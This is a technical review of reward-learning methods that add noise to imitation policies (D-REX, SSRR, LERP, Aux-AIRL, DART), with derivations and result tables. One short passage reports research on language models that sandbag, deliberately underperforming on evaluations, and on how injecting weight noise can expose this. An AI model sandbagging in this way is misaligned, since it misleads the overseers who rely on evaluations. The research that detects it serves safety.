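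Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured the same relationship in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, with 20 runs at each noise level. An S-shaped curve fitted the average returns almost perfectly, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.996. Such a curve either only rises or only falls, so a fit this close makes large reversals unlikely. But they added noise to agents trained to perform as well as possible, not to clones of a poor demonstrator. An agent that nearly always picks the best action has a $\beta$ close to 1, where noise does the most damage, so the result is weaker evidence about a clone that barely beats chance.

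Two studies with other kinds of noise suggest that a small amount can leave performance nearly unchanged. *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) compared trained policies with and without their built-in randomness. Removing the randomness rarely hurt performance, but in simple tasks, including a running cheetah, it often made no significant difference. The effect was clear for simulated humanoids, whose runs end when they fall over. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) added noise to what cloned robot policies observed. A small amount slightly improved performance on the PushT task and, when training data were scarce, on picking up a can and placing it. However, these policies had also trained on noisy observations, so the added noise recreated their training conditions, and the improvement is only weak evidence against the premise that more noise always makes behaviour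 worse.

### Cases in which noise helps or changes nothing

D-REX's own experiments include an exception to the rule that more noise makes behaviour worse. Without noise, the Breakout clone gets stuck because it never presses the button for a new ball. Its chance of picking the best action in that state is zero, so any noise is an improvement. With four actions and a noise level of $\eta=0.02$, the clone presses the button with probability 0.005 at each step, which restarts play after 200 steps on average. At $\eta=0.25$ the average wait is only 16 steps, but the clone plays worse once the ball is moving.

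In a game where the clone gets stuck, the average return can rise with the first bit of noise and fall afterwards. Starting the Atari noise levels slightly above zero is a sensible fix, but the measured curves then leave out zero noise, the one point where Brown and colleagues had reason to expect a reversal. Someone who applies D-REX to a new task has to notice if the clone gets stuck, or the ranking will put the stuck runs at the top.

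Noise can also occur where it makes no difference. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, give the example of a robot that idles for the first two seconds of a demonstration. Random actions during those two seconds matter much less than random actions in the middle of a manoeuvre, so two runs with the same amount of noise can differ widely in quality. This doesn't reverse the ranking on average, but it makes some labels wrong. The problem is bigger for short snippets than for whole runs, because if both snippets in a pair come from the idle period, their label carries almost no information about the task.

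The same researchers point out that random behaviour is not the worst behaviour. A cheetah acting at random should stay roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards scores lower. Under HalfCheetah's reward formula, running backwards at 1 m/s with all six torques at 0.5 earns −1.15 per step, or −1,150 over a full run, compared with about −200 for random twitching. If D-REX started from a clone that ran backwards, more noise would raise the clone's return, the fastest backward runs would rank highest, and the learned reward would probably favour running backwards. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the demonstrator beats random behaviour, but the learner cannot check that assumption without the true reward. Even when the assumption holds, adding random actions is unlikely to produce behaviour much worse than random, which is one reason to look for more systematic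 ways of degrading a policy.

Brown and colleagues mention very risky tasks in which it may be best always to do nothing, and leave them for future work. If the clone has learned to hold still, random actions will disturb it, and the ranking by noise level may still be correct. If the clone keeps acting when it should hold still, every random choice of "do nothing" is an improvement. Either way, D-REX's extra do-nothing runs would not belong at the bottom of the ranking. The problem can also arise in tasks that aren't dangerous. A HalfCheetah that applies no torque stays put and earns about 0, more than the clone's −115.9, though the researchers added do-nothing runs only for Atari.

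### A demonstrator who is not trying

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the true reward. If the demonstrator is underperforming on purpose, noise may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the skill. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, found this pattern when they added noise to language models' weights rather than their actions. Models that were deliberately doing badly on tests improved, while ordinary models mostly got worse. Later results are less consistent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the best noisy score averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 times on other tasks. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*,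 found that noise raised scores in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test when a prompt asked for poor performance, but recovered little of the lost performance when models had been trained to underperform.

### An objection without a test

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, object that a steady decline in performance as noise increases "may not hold in more complex domains". They raise this while comparing D-REX with their own method, which infers the quality of demonstrations from differences between several demonstrators. Their experiments do not test this objection, since they neither measure return against noise nor include D-REX for comparison.

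Their tasks would not have been a hard test anyway. They used four simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, where earlier researchers had already measured a decline. Their weaker demonstrations came from a partly trained agent whose actions, they note, were still better than random. That agent's average return on HalfCheetah was about 4,030, so it easily met D-REX's starting condition.

The objection is still plausible, because complex tasks offer more ways for the premise to fail. A long task has more places where a clone can get stuck and a random action can free it. The task may also be so fragile that almost any noise ruins it. Suppose a robot assembles a part in 200 steps, a single random action spoils the attempt, and only a finished part earns a reward. Even a clone that never fails on its own succeeds with probability $(1-\eta)^{200}$, about 1 in 30,000 at $\eta=0.05$. More noise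 never helps in this task, but nearly all runs with that much noise or more earn nothing. D-REX would still rank a run at $\eta=0.3$ above one at $\eta=0.6$, and the reward network would learn from a difference that doesn't affect the true return.

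## How much performance each level of noise costs

D-REX learns only from the order of the noise levels, so it treats a rise in noise that wrecks the behaviour the same as one that hardly affects it. Chen and colleagues object that this discards information, since a noise level is a number and the return lost between two levels varies from task to task. Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates those losses and trains the reward to reproduce them. The estimation may not be necessary, because a later study got results at least as good from noise-performance curves that the researchers made up.

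### The midpoint theorem

The objection rests on a short theorem. Take three runs with noise levels $\eta_1<\eta_2<\eta_3$ and learned returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Hold the two outer returns fixed and ask which $r_2$ gives the lowest ranking loss. The comparison between the outer runs doesn't involve $r_2$, which leaves

$$\log(1+e^{r_2-r_1})+\log(1+e^{r_3-r_2})=\log\big(1+e^{r_3-r_1}+e^{r_2-r_1}+e^{r_3-r_2}\big)$$

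Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on $r_2$. Their product is always $e^{r_3-r_1}$, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So $r_2-r_1=r_3-r_2$, or

$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}$$

The middle run's noise level does not affect its best learned return. If the noiseless run has a learned return of 10 and the fully random run has 0, the best value for the middle run is 5, whether its noise level is 1% or 50%. Over 1,000 steps, those noise levels produce about 10 and about 500 random actions.

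### How much force the theorem has

In real training, nothing holds the outer returns fixed. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that if the competitors split into two groups and one group wins every match between them, no finite set of strengths fits best, because moving the groups further apart always improves the fit. If the results are consistent all the way down the ranking, they determine only the order. D-REX's labels are always this consistent because they come from the noise levels themselves.

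The loss can therefore favour returns whose middle value is far from halfway between the other two. Returns of 2, 1 and 0 have an average loss of 0.25 over the three pairs, while returns of 20, 16 and 0 have an average loss of 0.006.

But this doesn't help D-REX, because the returns it learns depend on where training starts. If all three returns start equal, the best run's return rises as fast as the worst run's falls. One comparison pushes the middle run's return up and another pushes it down equally hard, so it stays exactly halfway between the other two at every step. Brown and colleagues also keep the returns from growing very large. On the robots they train each network for only 1,000 iterations and penalise large weights, and on Atari they stop when the error on held-out pairs no longer improves. So for three freely adjustable returns, the theorem's conclusion holds even without its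 assumption.

Learned returns can't be adjusted freely, because similar runs contain similar states and so collect similar rewards. Suppose a cheetah takes 10 strides without noise, an average of 9.9 at 1% noise, and 2 when acting randomly. If the reward depends only on strides, the learned returns are in the ratio 10 to 9.9 to 2, and no weight on strides can put the middle return halfway between the other two. A flexible network might find some other feature that separates the first two runs, but that feature would be hard to find. A 50-step snippet at 1% noise has a 60% chance of containing no random actions. Apart from the after-effects of earlier random actions, such a snippet is noiseless behaviour, so the network has no basis for scoring it lower.

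D-REX's noise schedules also rule out the extreme example. Their levels are evenly spaced, or nearly so, so a level's rank is a good guide to its size. The remaining part of the objection is that the loss tends towards a straight line, with each level lowering performance by about as much as the last, while the real curve may bend.

Even this is not quite right for the robots, because the noise levels in a pair of noisy runs must differ by at least 0.3. If the returns can be adjusted freely and start out equal, the first training step moves each level's return in proportion to the comparisons it wins minus those it loses. For the 20 robot levels, those totals are 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, 7, 5 and so on to −14. They fall by two per level in the middle and by one at each end, so the minimum gap also produces a crude S-shape.

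Chen and colleagues also object, more generally, that the Bradley–Terry formula suits choices between distinct options and not between robot trajectories, many of which are nearly the same. They take this from *LESS is More* (2020), which discusses the duplicates problem. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and both routes are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 1/2. If there is a second, almost identical left-hand route, each gets 1/3, so the robot goes left two times out of three. This is a serious problem for methods that compare a trajectory with all the alternatives at once, such as maximum-entropy IRL. But D-REX compares only two runs at a time, and a third run doesn't change the odds between them.

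### Fitting a curve to the scores

SSRR works in three phases. In the first, Chen and colleagues run AIRL on the demonstrations to get an initial policy and an initial reward $\tilde R$. They add random actions to the policy at various noise levels, as D-REX does with its cloned policy, and record the runs. They then score each run $\tau^i$ by summing the initial reward over its steps, $\tilde R(\tau^i)=\sum_t\tilde R(s_t^i,a_t^i)$.

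The second phase fits a smooth curve to these scores. The curve is a sigmoid with four adjustable parameters:

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0$$

Here $c$ sets the height of the drop, $x_0$ the noise level at which it is steepest, $k$ the steepness and $y_0$ the vertical position. The curve falls only if $c$ and $k$ have opposite signs. The researchers compare the fit to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations from a signal and keeps the slow trend. An individual score may be very inaccurate, but the curve averages over many of them.

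In the third phase, a new reward network $R_\theta$ learns to give each run a return equal to the height of the curve at its noise level:

$$L_{SSRR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau^i}\Big[\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t^i,a_t^i)-\sigma(\eta^i)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the final policy on $R_\theta$.

Suppose the fit to a large set of runs gives $c=100$, $k=-10$, $x_0=0.4$ and $y_0=0$. The table lists four invented runs from that set.

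| Noise level η | Score under the initial reward | Target from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 98.2 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 98.0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 26.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 |

The run at 1% noise happened to score higher than the noiseless one, but the curve gives the noiseless run the higher target. The targets at 1% and 50% noise are 98.0 and 26.9, whereas the theorem would place either run at 49.2, the midpoint of the two outer targets. If the new network predicts a return of 30 for the run at $\eta=0.5$, the squared error is about 9.6.

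Like D-REX, SSRR trains on snippets. Its snippets are 50 to 500 steps long, and it scales down the target in proportion to their length. A 100-step snippet of the 1,000-step run at $\eta=0.5$ has a target of 2.7. This scaling assumes that a run earns its return at a steady rate, which is reasonable for a running robot but much less so for a task with one decisive moment.

### How well the sigmoid fits

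Chen and colleagues chose a sigmoid because it fit the curves they had measured on ten tasks almost perfectly, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.996 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The agents in those experiments were trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, DQN and SAC). D-REX assumes that each added level of noise lowers performance by the same amount. Under that assumption, the mean $R^2$ was only 0.812 and the standard deviation was 0.153, so the model fits some tasks well and others poorly.

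The comparison favours the sigmoid because it has four parameters and a straight line has only two. On Atari the researchers measured only five noise levels, and a four-parameter curve can pass very close to five steadily falling points. The robot results, with 20 levels, are better evidence, and they suggest that real curves bend, and bend differently in different tasks.

A bigger difference between this experiment and SSRR is that the researchers fitted those curves to true returns, which are unavailable to SSRR. SSRR has to fit its curve to AIRL's scores, which depend on how closely a run resembles the demonstrator's behaviour, including its bad habits. The fitted curve therefore measures how quickly that resemblance fades as noise rises. AIRL's scores are also least reliable for very noisy runs, which look unlike anything it trained on. To address this, Chen and colleagues also add noise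 during AIRL training, in a variant called Noisy-AIRL.

Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrator's average return on three robots, well ahead of D-REX. But the full method changes both the noisy runs and the way the reward learns from them. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained both kinds of reward on the same noisy clones. On HalfCheetah, the correlation with true returns was then 0.883 for SSRR and 0.845 for D-REX, with standard deviations of 0.052 and 0.028 over five trials, so the curve may help slightly here.

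### Scaling the loss by the distance between levels

Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, accept the objection but keep the ranking loss. Their method, LERP, divides the difference in learned return by a number that depends on the two noise levels. For a run $\tau_j$ with less noise than $\tau_i$, the loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\Big(-\frac{\hat J(\tau_j)-\hat J(\tau_i)}{\sqrt{\log\eta_i-\log\eta_j}}\Big)\Big)$$

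The published formula has the two returns the other way round, which would reward the noisier run and is presumably a misprint.

The reasoning starts from a different picture of a poor demonstrator. Instead of acting at random now and then, the demonstrator misjudges the reward, seeing the true reward plus a random error of size $b$. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many random values, then choosing the action that looks best leads to the policy

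$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{\lambda Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ shrinks as the errors grow. Huo and colleagues show that the difference in value between demonstrators with errors of size $b_i$ and $b_j$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{b_i-b_j}$. They then extend the result to random actions, replacing $b$ with $\log\eta$.

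That last step is hard to accept as a derivation. A demonstrator who misjudges rewards will rarely choose a disastrous action, because a disaster still looks bad after a moderate error, whereas a uniformly random action is chosen without regard to consequences. Also, an upper bound on a difference doesn't determine how large the difference is. It seems best to treat the square root as a plausible weighting and judge it by its results.

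The table shows its effect on three pairs of noise levels. The last two columns give the difference in learned return at which the loss falls to 0.13.

| Noise levels | Divisor | Difference under LERP | Difference under D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.72 | 3.43 | 2 |

LERP requires a large difference between runs with very different noise levels, but only a small one between runs with similar levels. At the start of training, it also gives more weight to the close pairs, which Huo and colleagues describe as similar trajectories, where the comparison is most delicate.

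In LERP, only the ratio of the two noise levels matters, so going from 0.05 to 0.10 has the same effect as going from 0.45 to 0.90. This differs sharply from the S-shape that Chen and colleagues measured. On the invented SSRR curve above, the same two steps lower performance by about 2 points and 37 points. LERP assumes that the first few random actions cause most of the loss in performance, whereas an S-shaped curve can be flat at low noise levels. Both methods address the criticism that D-REX ignores the size of the noise, but they relate that size to performance differently.

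The formula breaks down at $\eta=0$. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the divisor is infinite and the loss is 0.69 whatever the learned returns are. If the formula is applied literally, the noiseless runs have no influence on the reward, although they are the best runs in the set. This affects the robot tasks, where the schedule runs from 0.00 to 0.95. An implementation could substitute a small number for zero, but the divisor then depends on the number chosen. In a comparison with $\eta=0.05$, the divisor is 1.98 if the substitute is 0.001 and 3.29 if it is $10^{-6}$. The Atari schedule avoids the problem by starting at 0.05.

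### LERP's results against D-REX

Huo and colleagues tested LERP on five robots and seven Atari games, again with partly trained PPO agents as demonstrators. The table gives the averages and standard deviations of true returns over nine trials.

| Task | Clone | D-REX | LERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 393.4 | 908.0 ± 461.5 | 1,106.8 ± 26.3 |
| Hopper | 973.2 | 1,541.1 ± 716.9 | 2,808.6 ± 471.4 |
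| Ant | 697.4 | 394.8 ± 173.6 | 612.7 ± 26.2 |
| Walker2d | 232.5 | 1,493.9 ± 316.3 | 1,825.7 ± 234.8 |
| Humanoid | 201.2 | 436.8 ± 201.8 | 633.7 ± 107.3 |
| Enduro | 113.5 | 565.0 ± 137.7 | 704.4 ± 211.8 |
| Kung Fu Master | 8,785.0 | 9,570.0 ± 3,501.2 | 19,520.0 ± 5,625.4 |
| Pong | −13.0 | −20.6 ± 0.4 | −8.2 ± 9.8 |
| Q*bert | 560.0 | 27,967.5 ± 12,629.1 | 9,622.5 ± 3,790.3 |
| Seaquest | 240.0 | 670.0 ± 51.5 | 762.0 ± 26.0 |
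| Space Invaders | 187.5 | 618.5 ± 126.8 | 936.0 ± 530.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 300.0 | 690.0 ± 122.1 | 758.0 ± 259.8 |

LERP beat D-REX on every task except Q\*bert, the game with the loophole. If the nine trials were independent, its lead was more than twice the standard error on seven of the other 11 tasks. On the other four, HalfCheetah, Enduro, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the lead could easily be luck. On Ant, both methods did worse than the plain clone. Huo and colleagues report that LERP beat the best demonstration on nine of the 12 tasks, by an average of 86% across all of them.

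They also checked how often each learned reward correctly ranked pairs of trajectories it had not trained on. LERP ranked 92.7% of the pairs correctly and D-REX 89.9%. On the sixth of the pairs with the most similar noise levels, LERP ranked 82.0% correctly and D-REX 76.3%. LERP's advantage is largest on these pairs, where the weighting should matter most, which is some evidence that the weighting helps.

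Other comparisons make it doubtful that the square root of a logarithm is the right formula. The researchers tried a variant, LERP-L, that replaces the factor $1/\sqrt{\log\eta_i-\log\eta_j}$ with the difference $|\eta_i-\eta_j|$. As written, this reverses the weighting, because the new factor is large for distant pairs and small for close ones. Yet on the noisy training runs, the LERP and LERP-L rewards correlated with true returns about equally well on four robots, and LERP-L's correlation was much higher on Humanoid (0.816 against 0.473). D-REX's correlations on the same runs were within 0.03 of LERP's on all five robots.

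Another variant, following *LESS is More*, based the weight on how similar the states and actions in the two trajectories were. It scored higher than D-REX on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, but only 356.3 on HalfCheetah and −7.1 on Walker2d. So weighting by similarity can raise or severely lower scores, depending on the similarity measure.

### The same problem in reward models for language models

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. A Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important because people choose the better answer equally often. Developers could in principle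 learn more from how often people disagree, but most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes several attempts to account for how strongly raters prefer one response to another. The developers of Llama 2 required a larger score difference when the preference was stronger. The developers of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference. Others replaced the certain label with a probability between 0.65 and 0.95. *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls these changes ad hoc because people choose the numbers by hand, without a model of how raters give graded ratings. It proposes learning the numbers from the ratings instead.

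LERP's divisor is open to much the same criticism. It also has a weaker basis than a human rater's report of a strong preference, because the rater is at least judging quality, while a noise level measures only how many actions were random.

### Replacing the sigmoid with other curves

In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested which of SSRR's steps mattered. They used two robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with demonstrations that averaged 1,085 and 1,130 respectively. To isolate the effect of the noise-performance curve, they trained AIRL once, recorded one set of noisy runs, and changed only the target for the new reward.

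Cui and colleagues also reported their results differently, averaging three runs of each experiment. For both SSRR and D-REX, Chen and colleagues had trained five rewards and chosen the one that correlated best with the true reward, which nobody could do on a real task.

The researchers first left out the curve and trained the new reward to reproduce AIRL's score for each run. This failed, with the resulting policies averaging −285 on HalfCheetah, about as bad as acting at random, and 1,018 on Hopper, slightly below the demonstrator. They suspect that AIRL's scores are too erratic on unfamiliar states, so a reward fitted to them extrapolates in the wrong direction.

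Next they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential, each fitted to AIRL's scores. Finally, on HalfCheetah, they stopped fitting and chose the parameters by hand. The hand-picked curves were

$$2-\frac{2}{1+e^{-5\eta}},\qquad 1-\eta,\qquad (1-\eta)^2,\qquad e^{-5\eta}$$

All four start at 1 and end at or near 0, but differ a lot in between. At $\eta=0.5$ their values are 0.15, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.08. The table gives the true return of the final policy in each of the three runs.

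| Target for the new reward | HalfCheetah, fitted | HalfCheetah, hand-picked | Hopper, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,727; 2,419; −699 | 2,409; 4,581; 3,137 | 2,106; 1,890; 1,755 |
| Linear | 499; 1,212; 753 | 3,919; 5,399; 5,522 | 2,174; 2,835; 2,332 |
| Quadratic | −60; 1,259; 1,125 | 1,423; 4,073; 2,066 | 981; 2,129; 1,781 |
| Exponential | 2,237; −486; −322 | 3,034; −397; 3,500 | 2,813; 1,899; 2,875 |
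| AIRL's own scores | −334; −273; −248 | – | 1,007; 1,023; 1,024 |

On Hopper, the fitted line and exponential averaged 2,447 and 2,529, higher than the sigmoid's 1,917. On HalfCheetah, the sigmoid had the highest average, 1,149, and was the only one of the four to beat the demonstrator on average, though barely. Cui and colleagues call the alternatives comparable to the sigmoid, but this makes all four look better than they were on HalfCheetah, where only six of the 12 runs beat the demonstration.

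With hand-picked curves, 11 of the 12 runs did. The averages were 3,376 for the sigmoid, 4,947 for the line, 2,521 for the quadratic and 2,046 for the exponential, each higher than for the fitted version. The hand-picked curves contain no information about HalfCheetah, so estimating how much each noise level reduces performance, which is the purpose of SSRR's second phase, seems to have made the results worse. Part of the reason may be scale, since the fitted curves get their scale from AIRL while the hand-picked ones always run from about 1 to about 0.

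The best target was the straight line, the shape that Chen and colleagues criticised D-REX for assuming. Unlike a ranking, a line also specifies how far apart two runs should be, but a method can evidently get those distances wrong and still do very well.

### What three runs can show

Cui and colleagues conclude that SSRR and D-REX surpass the demonstrator because both constrain the learned reward to be lower for noisier behaviour. They also suggest that the learned return needs to fall steeply as soon as noise appears, but their own results don't support this. Of the hand-picked curves, the line did best despite having the gentlest initial slope, and the exponential, which has the steepest, had the lowest average.

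The main conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. On HalfCheetah, the fitted sigmoid's three runs ranged from −699 to 2,419, and the standard error of their average was 945. The sigmoid's average beat the exponential's by 673, about half the standard error of the difference. The curves are therefore "comparable" only in the sense that three runs were too few to distinguish them. With that much spread, detecting a difference of 1,000 with any confidence would take about 20 runs per curve. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the runs shared one AIRL model and the researchers name AIRL training as one of the two main sources of instability.

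Two findings are firmer. Training on AIRL's own scores never beat the demonstrator in six attempts, and on Hopper it scored below 11 of the 12 runs that used a curve. The hand-picked line also beat the fitted line by more than 4,000, over seven times the standard error. For the other three shapes, the advantage of picking by hand is within about two standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs on each side.

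Reward correlation did not help identify the failures. The fitted sigmoid that led to a return of −699 had a correlation of 0.969 with the true reward, about the same as the one that led to a return of 1,727. Two different HalfCheetah experiments have the same reported correlation to ten digits, so at least one entry is probably a copying error.

The study also lacks the most direct test of its conclusion, because every curve specified both an order and a set of distances. Testing whether the order alone accounts for the results would require training a pure ranking loss on the same noisy runs, or using a curve that falls in uneven, arbitrary steps.

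### Building the rule into AIRL

If all that matters is that noisier runs score lower, AIRL could learn this directly, without a curve or a second reward network. Cui and colleagues' method, Aux-AIRL, adds an extra term to the loss that trains AIRL's discriminator. Write $V_\eta$ for the policy's expected learned return at noise level $\eta$, and choose a threshold $\eta_0$. The extra term is

$$L_{aux}=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\ge\eta_0}[V_\eta]-\mathbb{E}_{\eta<\eta_0}[V_\eta]$$

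Minimising it lowers the learned return of runs above the threshold and raises that of runs below it.

The term can be calculated with a standard identity. A noisy policy's return minus the original policy's return equals the expected sum of the advantages of the actions taken in the noisy policy's run. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the original policy's usual behaviour in that state. In AIRL's theory, the discriminator's function $f$ estimates this advantage, so the term reduces to the discounted sum of $f$ over the noisier runs minus the same sum over the less noisy ones. The whole method takes a single AIRL training run, whereas SSRR needs four stages of optimisation: AIRL, the curve, the new reward and the final policy.

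| Task | Demonstrator | AIRL | Aux-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,872.81 ± 87.13 | 2,191.64 ± 103.34 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,188.93 ± 31.00 | 1,453.61 ± 15.09 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors over three runs. Aux-AIRL beat AIRL by 17% on HalfCheetah and 22% on Hopper. The researchers also compared Aux-AIRL with Noisy-AIRL on Hopper, using one to four demonstrations. Aux-AIRL scored 21% to 27% higher each time, and its best score, 1,667.66, came with a single demonstration.

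Most of the improvement over the HalfCheetah demonstrator came from AIRL itself, which beat the demonstration by 73% without Aux-AIRL's extra term. AIRL also did better on HalfCheetah than the average SSRR policy with a fitted sigmoid, even though SSRR starts from an AIRL policy and reward. On Hopper, SSRR scored higher on average than Aux-AIRL with every fitted curve. The rule that noisier behaviour is worse is therefore enough for a modest gain, but SSRR can achieve more when its last stages go well.

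Cui and colleagues presented this as ongoing work and acknowledged its limits. Both tasks reward running faster, an aim that is easy to extrapolate. Aux-AIRL uses even less information than D-REX because it considers only whether a run's noise is above or below the threshold, not by how much. The two parts of the loss also conflict. AIRL's part favours behaviour like the demonstrator's, while the extra term is meant to lead away from it, and the researchers had not found a principled way to balance them.

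## States the learned reward has never seen

Cui and colleagues suspected that AIRL's raw scores made a poor training target because they were erratic on unfamiliar states. The same trouble can arise whenever a model learns from one set of states and then has to act in, or judge, another. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. If a model predicts an answer $y$ from an input $x$, covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use while the right answer for any given input stays the same:

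$$p_{use}(x)\neq p_{train}(x),\qquad p_{use}(y|x)=p_{train}(y|x)$$

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, measure the damage by splitting a cloned policy's error in use into two parts. The same split works for a learned reward. If $\ell(x)$ is the error on input $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{use}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{train}[\ell]+\big(\mathbb{E}_{use}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{train}[\ell]\big)$$

Ordinary training reduces only $\mathbb{E}_{train}[\ell]$, and the bracketed term is the error added by the shift in which states are visited. Suppose a learned reward is off by 0.1 per step on the noisy runs it was trained on. A new policy then spends 80% of its steps in similar states and 20% in states where the reward is off by 2. The average error rises from 0.1 to 0.48, and the added 0.38 comes from the shift.

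### Where the training data run out

D-REX and SSRR train several models in sequence, and each model can meet states that its training data lacked.

| Model | Learns from | Then has to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Demonstrations | States it reaches through its own mistakes |
| SSRR's initial reward | Demonstrations and runs of AIRL's policy | Runs at every noise level up to 1 |
| Final learned reward | Noisy runs | Runs of a policy that should be better than all of them |

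The clone's drift is the best known of these problems. *Physical AI* points out that a clone with low error on the demonstrations can still fail once each action affects the next state. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that a flawed demonstrator visits some states only by mistake, so the recordings themselves can mislead a clone.

D-REX does nothing to stop the drift, but this matters little as long as noise still makes the clone worse. SSRR avoids much of the drift because AIRL trains its policy in the simulator, on states the policy itself reaches. But SSRR also has to score the noisy runs with its initial reward, which D-REX never does. Noisy-AIRL is meant to make those scores more reliable.

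Both methods finish training the final reward before they start training the final policy, so if that policy reaches a state where the reward is far too high, nothing corrects the error. Noisy runs cover more states than the demonstrations, but most of the extra states come from worse behaviour.

### Noise that teaches a clone to recover

Laskey and colleagues used noise to counter the clone's drift two years before D-REX. Their method, DART, adds noise to the demonstrator's commands during recording. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course and the demonstrator steers it back, so the recording includes a recovery. The clone learns the demonstrator's corrections but not the noise.

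The amount of noise matters. For action errors between 0 and 1 and runs of $T$ steps, Laskey and colleagues prove that the clone's total error on its own runs differs from its total error on the noisy demonstrations by at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{KL}\big(p_{clone},\,p_{noisy}\big)}$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the clone's distribution of trajectories is from the disturbed demonstrator's. A demonstrator who always does the same thing in a given state never takes the clone's wrong actions, which makes the divergence infinite. Gaussian noise makes every action possible and the divergence finite. But the total error cannot exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only if the divergence is below 2.

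To reduce the divergence, the noise should resemble the clone's errors. In a task with a finite set of actions, it is best to swap the demonstrator's action for a different one as often as the clone and the demonstrator disagree. If they disagree on 8% of steps, the computer should swap the action on 8% of steps. DART estimates the clone's errors from one batch of demonstrations and adds matching noise while recording the next batch.

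Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries. Each clone trained on 40 demonstrations. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 49% of attempts, and DART in 79%. At a higher noise setting, DART succeeded in 72%. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the disturbances had become too large for the human demonstrators.

In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) avoid disturbing the demonstrator. They build on DAgger, which collects an expert's corrections in states the robot reaches by itself. They compare the robot's predicted actions with recorded ones to find which joints err most. They then estimate the size of the error by running the policy in simulation, pulling it back towards the recorded path with varying strength, and calculating how far it would stray without the pull. Finally, they add noise of that size to the recorded states and use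 a simple controller to generate a short path back.

They tested this on a simulated three-joint arm reaching through clutter, with a path-planning program as the expert. Cloning alone succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of corrections without added noise raised this to 87.3%, and five rounds with calibrated noise raised it to 89.3%. Averaged over the rounds, the noise added 2.8 percentage points, a small but fairly reliable gain. The best fixed amount of noise shrank as the policy improved, from 8–16 times the arm's typical movement per step in the first round to 2–4 times by the fourth.

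Both methods use noise for nearly the opposite purpose to D-REX. If a disturbance knocks the robot off balance, they teach the clone to recover, whereas D-REX ranks the whole stretch as worse behaviour. They therefore need only enough noise to mimic the clone's own errors, while D-REX needs enough to ruin the performance. They also aim to match the demonstrator rather than surpass it.

### How Noisy-AIRL trains the initial reward

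SSRR first uses noise to widen the range of states that AIRL's reward is trained on, a stage called Noisy-AIRL. It then uses noise to degrade the resulting policy and learn from the degraded behaviour what the demonstrator wanted.

In each training round, the current policy produces ten runs. About half have no noise, and the others have noise levels between 0.05 and 0.25. The discriminator and the policy then train much as in ordinary AIRL. Chen and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times for HalfCheetah and Hopper and 2,000 times for Ant, a robot with four legs. The discriminator's loss is

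$$L_D=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\eta}\Big[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\eta(a|s)}\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

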